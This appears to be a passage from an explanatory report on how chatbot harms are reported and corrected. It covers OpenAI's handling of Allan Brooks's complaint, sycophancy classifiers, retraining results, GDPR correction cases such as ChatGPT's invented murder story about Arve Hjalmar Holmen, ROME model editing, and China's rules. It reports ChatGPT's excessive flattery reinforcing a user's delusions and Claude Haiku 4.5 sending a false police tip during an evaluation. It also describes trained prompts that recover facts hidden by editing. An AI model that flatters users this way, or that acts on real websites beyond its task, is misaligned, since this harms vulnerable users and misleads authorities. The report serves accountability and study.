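Brooks next wrote to OpenAI's support desk to "formally report a deeply troubling experience". He described the psychological harm and the calls to government agencies, and offered full transcripts. After some automated messages, he received the advice about changing his name in ChatGPT and managing its stored memories.

He replied that this was a serious report of psychological harm and asked the desk to pass it to the Trust & Safety team, which deals with misuse and harm, or to the legal team. In its second answer, the desk explained that chatbots can make things up and encouraged him to give bad responses a thumbs-down. He wrote a third time and attached files of excerpts, but the next reply didn't address the details either.

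Brooks was describing a pattern that had built up over weeks, but the advice to use the thumbs-down button would have had him rate a single answer. OpenAI had also said that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably added to ChatGPT's flattery.

According to the complaint, a support agent eventually wrote that the case went beyond ordinary errors and revealed "a critical failure in the safeguards". So at least one person at the desk came to understand the report. But support agents don't train models, so their understanding achieves little unless they can pass the report to someone who does. Adler told Nolan that the desk had not escalated the case to Trust & Safety. He is sympathetic about the volume of messages and notes that many support staff aren't equipped to help people in crisis. Those difficulties explain a slow or clumsy first answer better than the third one, because by then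 Brooks had named the team that needed to see his report.

Journalists and Adler had more success than Brooks. When Nolan asked about the findings, OpenAI said that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress. The statement did not link the improvements to Brooks's emails.

### A warning signal that nobody used

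OpenAI could have noticed the problem without a complaint. It and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built and publicly released classifiers to detect signs of unhealthy interaction in a chatbot's messages, Futurism reports. Adler ran them on one of Brooks's conversations, which contained more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. The table shows how many of those messages each classifier flagged.

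| What the classifier looks for | Share of ChatGPT's messages flagged |
|---|---:|
| Affirming that the user is unique | 90.9% |
| Unwavering agreement | 85.9% |
| Excessive validation | 83.2% |
| Constant positivity | 81.8% |

The rates varied between conversations, and their meaning depends on how often the classifiers flag messages in harmless conversations. If the validation classifier flagged 40% of ordinary messages, a single flag would be nearly worthless as evidence. But 200 ordinary messages would produce about 80 flags, give or take 14, while a rate of 83.2% would produce 166. The real margin is wider because messages in one conversation resemble each other, but 166 flags would still be a good reason to review the conversation. They would not prove that the user was deluded, because someone with a good idea might also receive a lot of agreement.

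Adler told Nolan that this signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI's researchers had worked with MIT on a study of heavy users, published in March 2025, which gave them the idea of prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some employees considered the study too small and poorly designed, and the idea was set aside until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. The researchers had proposed the reminder before Brooks asked about pi, though it might not have stopped him.

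Brooks's lawyers argue in the complaint that OpenAI could have intervened, because ChatGPT already refuses requests for the full text of copyrighted books. The comparison is only partly fair, because ChatGPT can recognise a request for a whole book from one message, while most of the harm in Brooks's conversation came from repetition. The classifier results are stronger evidence, since they show that software could detect the pattern.

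### People who read flagged conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that when the company detects a user planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to a small team of people who can ban the account. Brooks threatened nobody, so his conversation would not have been sent to them.

*Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, an investigation supported by the Pulitzer Center, an American journalism charity, describes the team as a "tiny group" that is responsible for searching millions of messages and can't keep up. One woman, Sarah, felt her job amounted to reading people's diaries.

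Hiring more readers would help only up to a point. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. If a reader spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 93,000 hours a week, or some 2,700 full-time staff. A case like Brooks's would need far longer. Reading his transcripts at 250 words a minute would take nearly 67 hours.

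Software therefore has to choose which conversations people read, and it makes many mistakes when the behaviour is rare. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. Each false alarm also exposes a private conversation to a stranger.

People also read users' ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and some of these prompts contain sensitive personal information, as Cox (2026) showed from leaked documents in *Inside 'Project Lily'*. Users therefore lose some privacy to human review even when nobody is checking on their safety. A reviewer who is judging the quality of answers may also have no instructions for dealing with a person in crisis.

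### Retraining for sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the five-step process behind the October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model: define the possible harms, measure them, check the definitions with outside experts, change the model and product, and measure again. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses and used them both to teach the model and to grade it.

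The mental health experts who worked on the update came from OpenAI's network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists. Their work included writing ideal responses, rating the models' answers and advising on the approach. This is closer to InstructGPT's training than to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the people judging the answers had relevant expertise and weren't the ones being praised. OpenAI lists evaluations, real conversations and user research as sources for its measurements, but doesn't mention complaints to the support desk.

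The table shows the claimed results. The reductions measured in real use and the automated test scores compare the new model with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, which Brooks had used.

| Type of conversation | Fewer poor responses in real use | Fewer poor responses, judged by clinicians | Automated test, August | Automated test, October |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
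| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 80% | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians' figures, based on more than 1,800 responses in difficult conversations, are the most useful for judging whether someone like Brooks would now be safer. They also show the smallest improvement. OpenAI doesn't say how often each model responded poorly, but if GPT-4o had done so in half of the conversations about psychosis and mania, a 39% reduction would leave poor responses in about 30%.

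Clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of responses. If they rated half of all responses as poor, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54. Professional judgment is a better guide than a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but experts still often disagree about what a chatbot should say to a person in crisis.

The automated scores probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which puts the older model at a disadvantage. A new model with different weaknesses would score better even if it were no safer overall. Training and grading with the same guides may have raised the scores further. OpenAI had also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and sent some sensitive conversations to safer models, so retraining may not explain all of the reductions seen in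 real use.

The update may have had at least one side effect. OpenAI found that the rate of made-up answers on a set of 4,000 short factual questions rose from 49% to 52%, a small increase but larger than chance would usually produce. Another change in the same update could have caused it.

Georgetown Law (2025) criticises OpenAI for not explaining why it chose these three categories and left out others, such as substance abuse, or how it identified the problematic conversations. OpenAI warns that future figures may not be comparable. Adler, quoted in Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis*, objects more broadly that companies are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them.

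Long conversations are the hardest test of whether the update would have helped Brooks. OpenAI reports over 95% reliability in a set of challenging long conversations. If that means 95% of replies, a conversation with 200 replies would still contain about ten bad ones. In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. Users in internal tests had no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. But the summaries cover self-harm and harm to others, and Brooks's delusions involved neither.

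### What outsiders found

Independent tests support the claim of improvement but also show that problems remain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the MIT lab found the newer model significantly better in simulated mental health crises. But eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* reports that when a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist in Britain role-played patients with various conditions, the free version of ChatGPT missed clear warning signs and failed to challenge irrational beliefs. These few role-plays show that the retraining had not eliminated the problem, though not how often it occurs.

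In 2026, Common Sense Media, an American group that assesses technology for children, ran a much larger test, with more than 4,000 prompts in all. It examined ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra protections for users aged 13 to 17 that OpenAI launched on 18 August. The group tested ChatGPT shortly before the launch and repeated the same prompts afterwards. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on 7 October by the group's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, rated the product an "unacceptable risk".

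ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and, as Fried (2026) notes in *Not safe for kids*, generally didn't give instructions for suicide or self-harm. But it missed more than one in four cases in which the testers thought it should have referred a teenager to crisis support. OpenAI answered that its own, larger data showed more hotline information appearing to users under 18 in that period. That increase doesn't show that ChatGPT missed a smaller share of cases, because more teenagers may have been using it or talking about a crisis.

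Parental alerts give someone outside the conversation a way to correct problems in it. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, testers could discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour without triggering an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute infers that the system responds to an account's history more than to the severity of a message.

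OpenAI says that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Both explanations fit the results, since an account with weeks of history would also have had time to link. Testers could distinguish between them by creating new accounts, confirming the link, waiting a few days and then sending the messages. A parent who has just set up the controls may not know that they aren't active yet.

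The two sides also disagree about age. Adult-registered test accounts never switched to the teen version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI says it deliberately relies on several signals and may need up to two weeks to estimate a user's age, and that it adds some protection in the meantime. Caution makes sense because people can lie about their age, but a 13-year-old who tells the truth still has to wait for full protection.

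ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates. The institute says it has full editorial independence. The funding gave it no obvious reason to be harsh in this case.

### People with no feedback button

Brooks could at least write to support as a customer and quote his own transcripts. The agencies he warned had never seen the conversation, so they had no ChatGPT answers to rate. They could ignore his emails, but they probably didn't know that ChatGPT had helped write them. His brother noticed that something was wrong but could only tell Brooks, who took the concern back to ChatGPT.

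The consequences can be far worse. Families of victims of a February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging that it flagged an account but failed to alert the authorities, according to Particle News' *OpenAI faces new scrutiny over missed police alerts*, a summary of other outlets' coverage. OpenAI says it has since strengthened its rules for referring cases to the police, and chief executive Sam Altman has apologised publicly. If the allegation is right, OpenAI detected the problem but made the wrong decision about what to do next. The families could not have reported the conversation, and they went to court only after the shooting. Referring more cases to the police might prevent some attacks, but it would also mean reporting many people who would never have hurt anyone.

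Sometimes there is no user to complain either. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reported that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, which limited the damage but also made it unlikely that a police complaint would lead back to the model. Anthropic seems to have discovered the tip only by checking its own systems. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", and Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

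## False statements about people: correction requests under European privacy law

A chatbot can harm people who have never used it by making false statements about them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in the European Union, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, covers information about any identifiable person. Article 5(1)(d) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct errors without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, and Article 17 lets them demand erasure in certain circumstances. If an organisation refuses, the person can complain to a regulator.

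A bank can correct a wrong date of birth by changing one database entry, but a language model has no such entry, and the same parameters contribute to answers about many people. If the model learned little about someone in training, it may give a different date each time, so there is no single wrong date to replace. The GDPR doesn't specify a technical remedy, whereas China's rules on generative AI mention retraining.

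### Italy's demand for a correction tool

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante objected to a bug that had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, and to false information in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy.

Two weeks later the Garante set nine conditions for lifting the order. Most concerned privacy notices, the legal basis for training, the right to object and age checks. Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) explains that another required OpenAI to offer tools for people, including non-users, to get false data about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically unfeasible.

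OpenAI only partly met this condition, but ChatGPT returned to Italy anyway. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the company introduced a form for objections and erasure requests but said it was still researching correction. People could send correction requests through the same form or by email.

In November 2023 OpenAI told the Garante that it responded to correction requests by fixing errors where possible, for example by fine-tuning, and otherwise by keeping the person's information out of ChatGPT's output. It said it had also trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, except about public figures. Its account did not cover how often the corrections worked.

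OpenAI also pointed out that ChatGPT warned users about possible errors. A task force of European regulators concluded in May 2024 that such warnings help with transparency but don't release the company from its duty of accuracy.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, but none of the fine was for false statements. It consisted of €9 million for failings in legal basis, transparency and age checks, €5.68 million for not running an information campaign as ordered, and €320,000 for not notifying the Garante of the data leak. The Garante had also accused OpenAI of breaching the accuracy rule, but classed this as a continuing violation because OpenAI was still working on accuracy. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator where a company has its main European base leads on cross-border cases. Because the violation was continuing and OpenAI had been established in Ireland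 since February 2024, the Garante sent the accuracy question to the Irish Data Protection Commission.

The Court of Rome annulled the Garante's entire decision on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) explains that the judgment concerned only who had the power to decide. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before OpenAI's move to Ireland. The court disagreed, holding that the Garante should have transferred the whole case because it had not made its final decision before the move. PPC Land (2026) notes that other European regulators had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

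The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes "a lot of noise" but one fine so far, which no longer stands.

### Two complaints waiting in Ireland

The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has filed two complaints about ChatGPT's accuracy. The first, from April 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth. Fortune (2024) identified the complainant as Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner who founded noyb. According to the complaint, Schrems asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date, and OpenAI replied that this was impossible.

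That is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI had told the Garante five months earlier. The company may have concluded that fine-tuning wouldn't work for a date of birth, but its stated procedure should then have led it to block the output. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that OpenAI said it could block certain prompts but not correct the data.

The Austrian regulator first tried to settle the complaint, then decided that the case was not Austria's alone to handle. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the Irish regulator passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025 and that it was still pending late that year.

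The second, far more serious complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder a third and was serving 21 years in prison. Holmen does have three sons and comes from Trondheim, where ChatGPT set the story. He feared that people who read it would think there is "no smoke without fire".

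Holmen complained to OpenAI and got a template reply. In March 2025, noyb (2025) took his case to the Norwegian regulator. It asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and "fine-tune" the model to give accurate results about him. It also proposed a fine and a temporary restriction on the use of his data.

noyb tried to keep the case out of Ireland, arguing that OpenAI's small Dublin office mostly employed sales staff and had no real control over the model. That failed, and the Irish regulator now leads the case. noyb still listed it as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing, with no new entry since June 2025. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which covers its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, has headings for transparency, legal basis and the right to object, but none for accuracy or correction.

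The Irish regulator may first have to decide whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data. Jansen raises this question in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* and suggests that the answer depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. ChatGPT presented Holmen's supposed crimes as fact, with a date, a place and a prison sentence, so his is a strong case for applying the accuracy rule.

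### Blocking, searching and retraining

OpenAI could respond to a request like Holmen's in four ways.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a name | The text users receive | Hides true statements and affects people with the same name |
| Adding web search | The information available for one answer | Fails if the chatbot doesn't search or finds bad pages |
| Retraining | Many parameters | Slow, and may not remove one particular error |
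| Model editing | Parameters in one or a few layers | Often fails in realistic tests |

Blocking a name is the quickest fix, but a filter that looks only for the name affects everyone who shares it. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. The block affected every David Mayer, including any who wanted help with a job application. Users found that ChatGPT also refused to write several other names, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had falsely described as a criminal, and Guido Scorza, a board member of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority.

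Web search puts current pages about a person into the model's context, so the answer can rely on them instead of the parameters. noyb says the false story about Holmen disappeared because of search. But Holmen is now easy to look up, because news reports about his complaint explain that the accusation was false. There may be no such pages about someone who hasn't been in the news, and the model might then make something up. Search can also introduce errors, as it did when Grok found the "MechaHitler" meme.

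The person concerned would also find it difficult to check that a false story has gone. If the story still appeared in one out of 200 ChatGPT answers, someone who asked 20 times would have about a 90% chance of never seeing it. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence would take about 600 answers without the story. OpenAI could run such a test automatically, but few complainants could.

Retraining can reduce invention in general, for example by teaching a model to respond that it has no information about a person. This may suit private individuals better than correcting each false statement. But OpenAI's training to refuse private questions had an exception for public figures, and ChatGPT's story portrayed Holmen as one. If that training was already in place when Holmen asked, the invented murders may have made a refusal less likely.

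Removing false training data wouldn't necessarily prevent false statements about a person, since the training data may contain no false statements about them. heise online describes a court reporter whom ChatGPT falsely described as a criminal because it mixed him up with the cases he had covered. His articles could all have been accurate. Deleting them might stop the confusion, but it would also remove true information about his work.

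### How ROME changes a stored fact

Model editing comes closest to correcting a database entry. One well-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?" The correct answer is Horacio Coppola. If a model gave a different name, ROME could be used to try to correct it.

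A language model processes text through a stack of layers. ROME treats part of one layer as a store of keys and values. A key is a list of numbers representing what the model has just read, such as Grete Stern's name. A matrix of parameters, $W$, converts the key $k$ into a value, $v=Wk$, which carries information about Stern to the later layers. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a layer that seems to retrieve facts about people and things. Meng and colleagues found it by disrupting the model's calculations and seeing which parts they had to restore to recover the right answer.
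2. Run the model on several texts that mention Grete Stern and average the keys at the end of the name. Call the result $k_*$.
3. Keep the parameters fixed and adjust the value at that point until the model answers "Horacio Coppola". Call this value $v_*$.
4. Replace $W$ with a new matrix, $\hat W$, that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and changes the values of other keys as little as possible.

For the last step, let the columns of $K$ be keys collected from ordinary text. The aim is to make the squared size of $(\hat W-W)K$ as small as possible while satisfying $\hat Wk_*=v_*$. The standard method for minimising something under a condition (Lagrange multipliers) gives

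$$(\hat W-W)\,C=\Lambda k_*^{\top},\qquad C=KK^{\top}$$

where $\Lambda$ is an unknown column of numbers and $\top$ turns a column into a row. $C$ records how strongly each feature of the keys appears in ordinary text, and which features appear together. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of $C$ and choosing $\Lambda$ to satisfy the condition gives

$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,k_*^{\top}C^{-1}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

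The term in brackets is the difference between the value the edit should produce and the one the layer produces now. The rest of the fraction determines how to spread that change across the matrix. The added matrix is "rank one", meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that keys and values have only two entries. The first entry of the value supports the wrong husband and the second supports Coppola. Stern's key contains two features, the first of which is more common in other text:

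$$k_*=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad W=\begin{pmatrix}2&3\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The layer currently returns $(5,1)$ for Stern, which favours the wrong man. The editor wants $(1,5)$, a change of $(-4,4)$. The formula assigns a quarter of this change to the common feature and three quarters to the rarer one:

$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}2&3\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-4\\4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14&\tfrac34\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&3\end{pmatrix}$$

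The new matrix returns $(1,5)$ for Stern, as intended, but it also affects anyone whose key shares a feature with hers. A person with only the common feature, $(1,0)$, previously got the value $(2,1)$ and now gets $(1,2)$, so the edit reverses which answer the layer favours for them. Real keys have thousands of entries and usually overlap less. The formula limits such side effects but doesn't rule them out.

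### From near-perfect scores to realistic tests

The early tests that suggested editing had almost solved the problem were much easier than real use. When Yang and colleagues repeated the usual kind of test, the six methods they examined succeeded about 96% of the time on average. In these tests, researchers asked the model exactly the same question as in the edit and cut its answer off at the length of the correct one. They also used "teacher forcing", which *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes as giving the model the correct answer along with the question and having it predict every word at once. If the model gets one word wrong, it still predicts the next from the correct words before it.

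Suppose an answer has three tokens and the model has a 90% chance of getting each one right when the earlier ones are correct. A test that uses teacher forcing and counts matching tokens would give an average score of 90%, but the model writing by itself would get the whole answer right only about 73% of the time.

Yang and colleagues instead let the models write their own answers after ordinary instructions, and had another model judge those answers. They used real questions that each model had got wrong. The table shows ROME's results when they made one edit at a time.

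| Model | Usual test | Realistic test | Realistic test, reworded question |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 95.5% | 58.5% | 41.1% |
| Mistral-7b | 84.5% | 55.5% | 43.5% |
| Llama-3-8b | 98.7% | 69.1% | 57.0% |

ROME was one of the better methods. On Llama-2, the six methods averaged 38.5%, and a restricted form of fine-tuning came first with 61.1%. Two newer methods, GRACE and WISE, did worst, mainly because the edited models added false information after the correct answer. The usual tests did not detect this because they cut the answer short. An answer that begins correctly but ends with an invented conviction would not be a correction for someone like Holmen.

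Success fell to about 10% when Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits in sequence. The formula for ROME suggests this happens partly because each edit slightly changes the values for earlier keys that overlap with the new one, and these changes add up. A company with hundreds of millions of users could quickly receive more than 1,000 correction requests. The models in this study had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger models and newer methods may do better, but a regulator couldn't assume that without a realistic test.

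### When the old answer comes back

Even a successful edit may only hide the old answer. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that models edited with ROME or MEMIT, a related method that makes many edits at once, still encoded the original facts. The edits seemed to work by making the model attend too strongly to the edited subject, which suppressed the original fact. Switching off a small selection of the edited weights brought the old answers back. The researchers learned this selection from a small set of edits, and it also worked on facts outside that set.

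This requires access to the weights, which OpenAI doesn't give ChatGPT's users. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes a way to recover old facts from an edited model without changing any weights. The researchers trained an addition to the prompt that steers the model back towards its earlier answer. Across three models and five editing methods, a version made of numbers recovered 80.07% of the edited facts that the researchers had kept out of its training. An ordinary user can't type that version into a chatbot, but the researchers also produced a text version that works through a normal chat interface.

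These attacks are deliberate, so they don't show how often an edited fact would reappear in ordinary use. They matter more when the aim is to remove a true but private fact, such as an address, because someone may want to recover it. ChatGPT's old story about Holmen was false, so recovering it would reveal nothing about him, though someone could still use it to embarrass him.

Holmen's case also shows a limit of editing that better methods might not overcome. ROME needs a subject, a relation and a new answer, such as Stern, marriage and Coppola. The correct statement about Holmen is that he has committed no crime, and ChatGPT could contradict it by accusing him of any crime. An edit that removes the false murder claim might not prevent a false claim of fraud.

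### Does an output block count as a correction?

Holmen feared that somebody would read the story and believe it. One argument for accepting a block is that it prevents this if it reliably stops the story from appearing, whatever remains in the parameters. The law requires reasonable steps, and in 2023 the Garante was willing to accept erasure where correction was unfeasible. Requiring a change to the parameters could also produce a worse result, since an edit might fail when a user rewords the question, or damage answers about other people. If ROME and MEMIT merely suppress facts, as *One Mask to Rule Them All* suggests, then editing differs less from blocking than it seems to.

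Blocking output is a much less convincing remedy when someone asks for a correction. Schrems wanted ChatGPT to stop giving a wrong date of birth. Blocking all answers about him would achieve that, but it would also keep the public from learning true things about a well-known campaigner, and it would block answers about other people called Max Schrems. A user might still get the false date by misspelling the name or describing Schrems without naming him. If the filter operates only in ChatGPT, other products built on the same model could go on giving the false date. A company that can satisfy the law with a cheap filter also has less reason to make its models accurate.

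Part of the disagreement is about whether a model's parameters contain personal data. OpenAI told the Garante that its models are not databases. If the false data exists only in ChatGPT's output, blocking that output removes it completely, whereas a block would only hide data that the parameters also contain. OpenAI's view makes blocking easier to defend, but it also implies that each new false answer is a new piece of inaccurate data, which blocking earlier answers would not excuse.

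When a model accuses a private person of an invented crime, blocking their name is probably acceptable as a first response, because stopping the accusation quickly matters more than having a chatbot describe them correctly. The block should apply wherever the company offers the model, and it should use context to avoid affecting other people with the same name. The company should also test it with misspelled names and indirect descriptions, and tell the person the results. When the model gets one detail about a public figure wrong, such as a date, blocking the name removes too much to count as a correction. A filter that catches only the false date would be better, but the company would still need search or retraining to supply the right one.

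## Complaint and retraining duties in law: China's rules compared with others

European privacy law gives people a right to have false data about them corrected but lets the company choose the method. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services name retraining as a method and require companies to accept complaints. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the measures with six other agencies. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China.

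Article 14 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, AGORA translation) requires a provider that discovers illegal content to act promptly, for example by stopping the model from generating it. The provider must also report to the authorities and make corrections through "measures such as model optimization training" (further training of an existing model, such as fine-tuning). Article 15 requires providers to offer an easy way to complain, publish a procedure with deadlines for replies, and tell users the outcome. Users can also complain directly to the authorities under Article 18.

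The two duties are only loosely connected. A provider can satisfy Article 15 by telling the user it has decided to change nothing. A complaint leads to a duty to correct only if it shows the provider that some content is illegal. Even then, the words "such as" allow remedies other than retraining, presumably including a filter.

### The deadline that China dropped

The first draft, from April 2023, was much stricter (English text in Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*). If a provider found forbidden content or a user reported it, the provider had to filter it and, within three months, use methods such as optimization training to stop the model from generating it again. Open Legal Blog Archive's *Key takeaways from China's finalized generative artificial intelligence measures* (2023) confirms that the final version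 left this requirement out.

The final version also covers fewer faults. The draft deadline applied to any content that broke the measures, which required generated content to be "true and accurate", so it would have covered a wrong date of birth. The final Article 14 applies only to illegal content, and the measures now call for effective steps to increase accuracy. The false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen would probably still count as illegal, because the measures forbid harming people's reputations. A wrong date of birth would more likely fall under Article 11, which requires providers to handle requests to modify personal information but doesn't specify how.

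There were good reasons to drop the deadline. OpenAI took about eight months to announce a fix for ChatGPT's goblin problem, and it is very hard to prove that a language model will never repeat something. A company facing a fixed deadline might train its model to refuse the whole subject, which would satisfy the regulator but frustrate users. But without a deadline, a company can rely on a filter indefinitely and never correct the fault in the model's parameters.

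### How the technical standard tests a model

A duty to retrain remains in the technical standard that accompanies the law. An early draft from October 2023 called for providers to improve the model through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other methods when they discovered problems. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated that draft in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The final standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which CSET translated in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), keeps a similar rule and took effect on 1 November 2025.

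The standard is formally a recommendation, but it supports the process companies use to file their models with the regulator. More than 700 products had completed that process by December 2025, according to Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025). Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard. The table shows its main tests.

| What the test measures | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
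|---|---:|---:|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 for human checks and 1,000 for automated checks | At least 90% of answers contain none of 31 listed risks |
| Refusal of forbidden questions | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Willingness to answer other questions | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at most 5% |

The questions a general-purpose model should answer include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its model refuse all political questions.

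The safety test applies to the model's output before any further processing. An output filter therefore can't help a failing model pass, and the company has to change the model or perhaps its system prompt. This gives companies a stronger reason to retrain than Article 14 does, at least before launch.

However, the 90% pass mark can hide a serious fault. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks, which include inciting people to subvert state power, promoting violence and various kinds of discrimination. It requires only 20 on each of the other 14, one of which is endangering someone's physical or mental health. In a bank of 2,000 questions with the minimum on health, a model that failed every health question and passed everything else would score

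$$1-\frac{20}{2000}=99\%$$

Williams and colleagues' experiment had the same problem, because a chatbot that harmed 2% of its users could look fine on average. Setting a separate pass mark for each risk would fix this with little extra work, though 20 questions are too few to measure a failure rate precisely.

Companies also build their own question banks, which they should update every month. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. If a company uses the same questions to improve and test the model, a better score may mean only that the model has learned those questions.

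The rules on complaints are easier to satisfy. A company must offer at least one working channel, such as a telephone number or an email address, and set its own time limits. Assessors check its records against those limits. A company could apparently pass by sending every complainant a template reply on time, even if the replies were as unhelpful as those Allan Brooks received from OpenAI.

Under another part of the standard, complaints can lead to retraining. Companies must employ monitoring staff, whose duties include analysing complaints, and assessors look for records showing that the monitoring improved the model's output. If monitoring reveals a safety problem, the company must deal with it promptly and improve the model through "targeted fine-tuning of instructions, reinforcement learning, and other methods". But the standard sets no deadline and doesn't require the company to show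 the complainant what changed. CSET doubts that the stricter requirements can be enforced, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

### Corrections that users may not want

China's rules forbid some content that almost anyone would consider harmful to users, such as defamation, invasion of privacy and discrimination. But the 31 risks also include harming the national image and undermining social stability. In a note on an earlier draft, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024) described the standard as primarily a way to stop AI from generating content the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography and bullying to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

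Suppose a user complains that a chatbot avoided a question about a political protest. The company must reply to the user, but Article 14 gives it no reason to make the chatbot answer more openly, and a full answer might be illegal. If the chatbot had answered accurately and the authorities objected, the company would have to correct an answer that had helped the user. Retraining can therefore make a model more compliant with the law but less useful to the person using it.

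This also makes complaint statistics hard to interpret. A large number of successful complaints could mean that companies are fixing dangerous advice, or that people are reporting political speech. Readers would need a breakdown by subject, with examples, to tell the two apart.

### Rules against excessive flattery

China's newer rules on human-like chatbots address flattery, which its 2023 measures don't mention. The newer rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. Article 8 prohibits catering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

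The prohibition may be narrower than it looks. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, links the three elements, so excessive catering is prohibited only if it causes dependence and damages the user's relationships. Under that reading, calling a silly business idea brilliant would not break the rule. The rules also exclude question-answering services and work assistants that don't involve continuing emotional interaction. Brooks began by asking ChatGPT about pi, and it isn't obvious when such a conversation would become emotional enough for the rules to apply.

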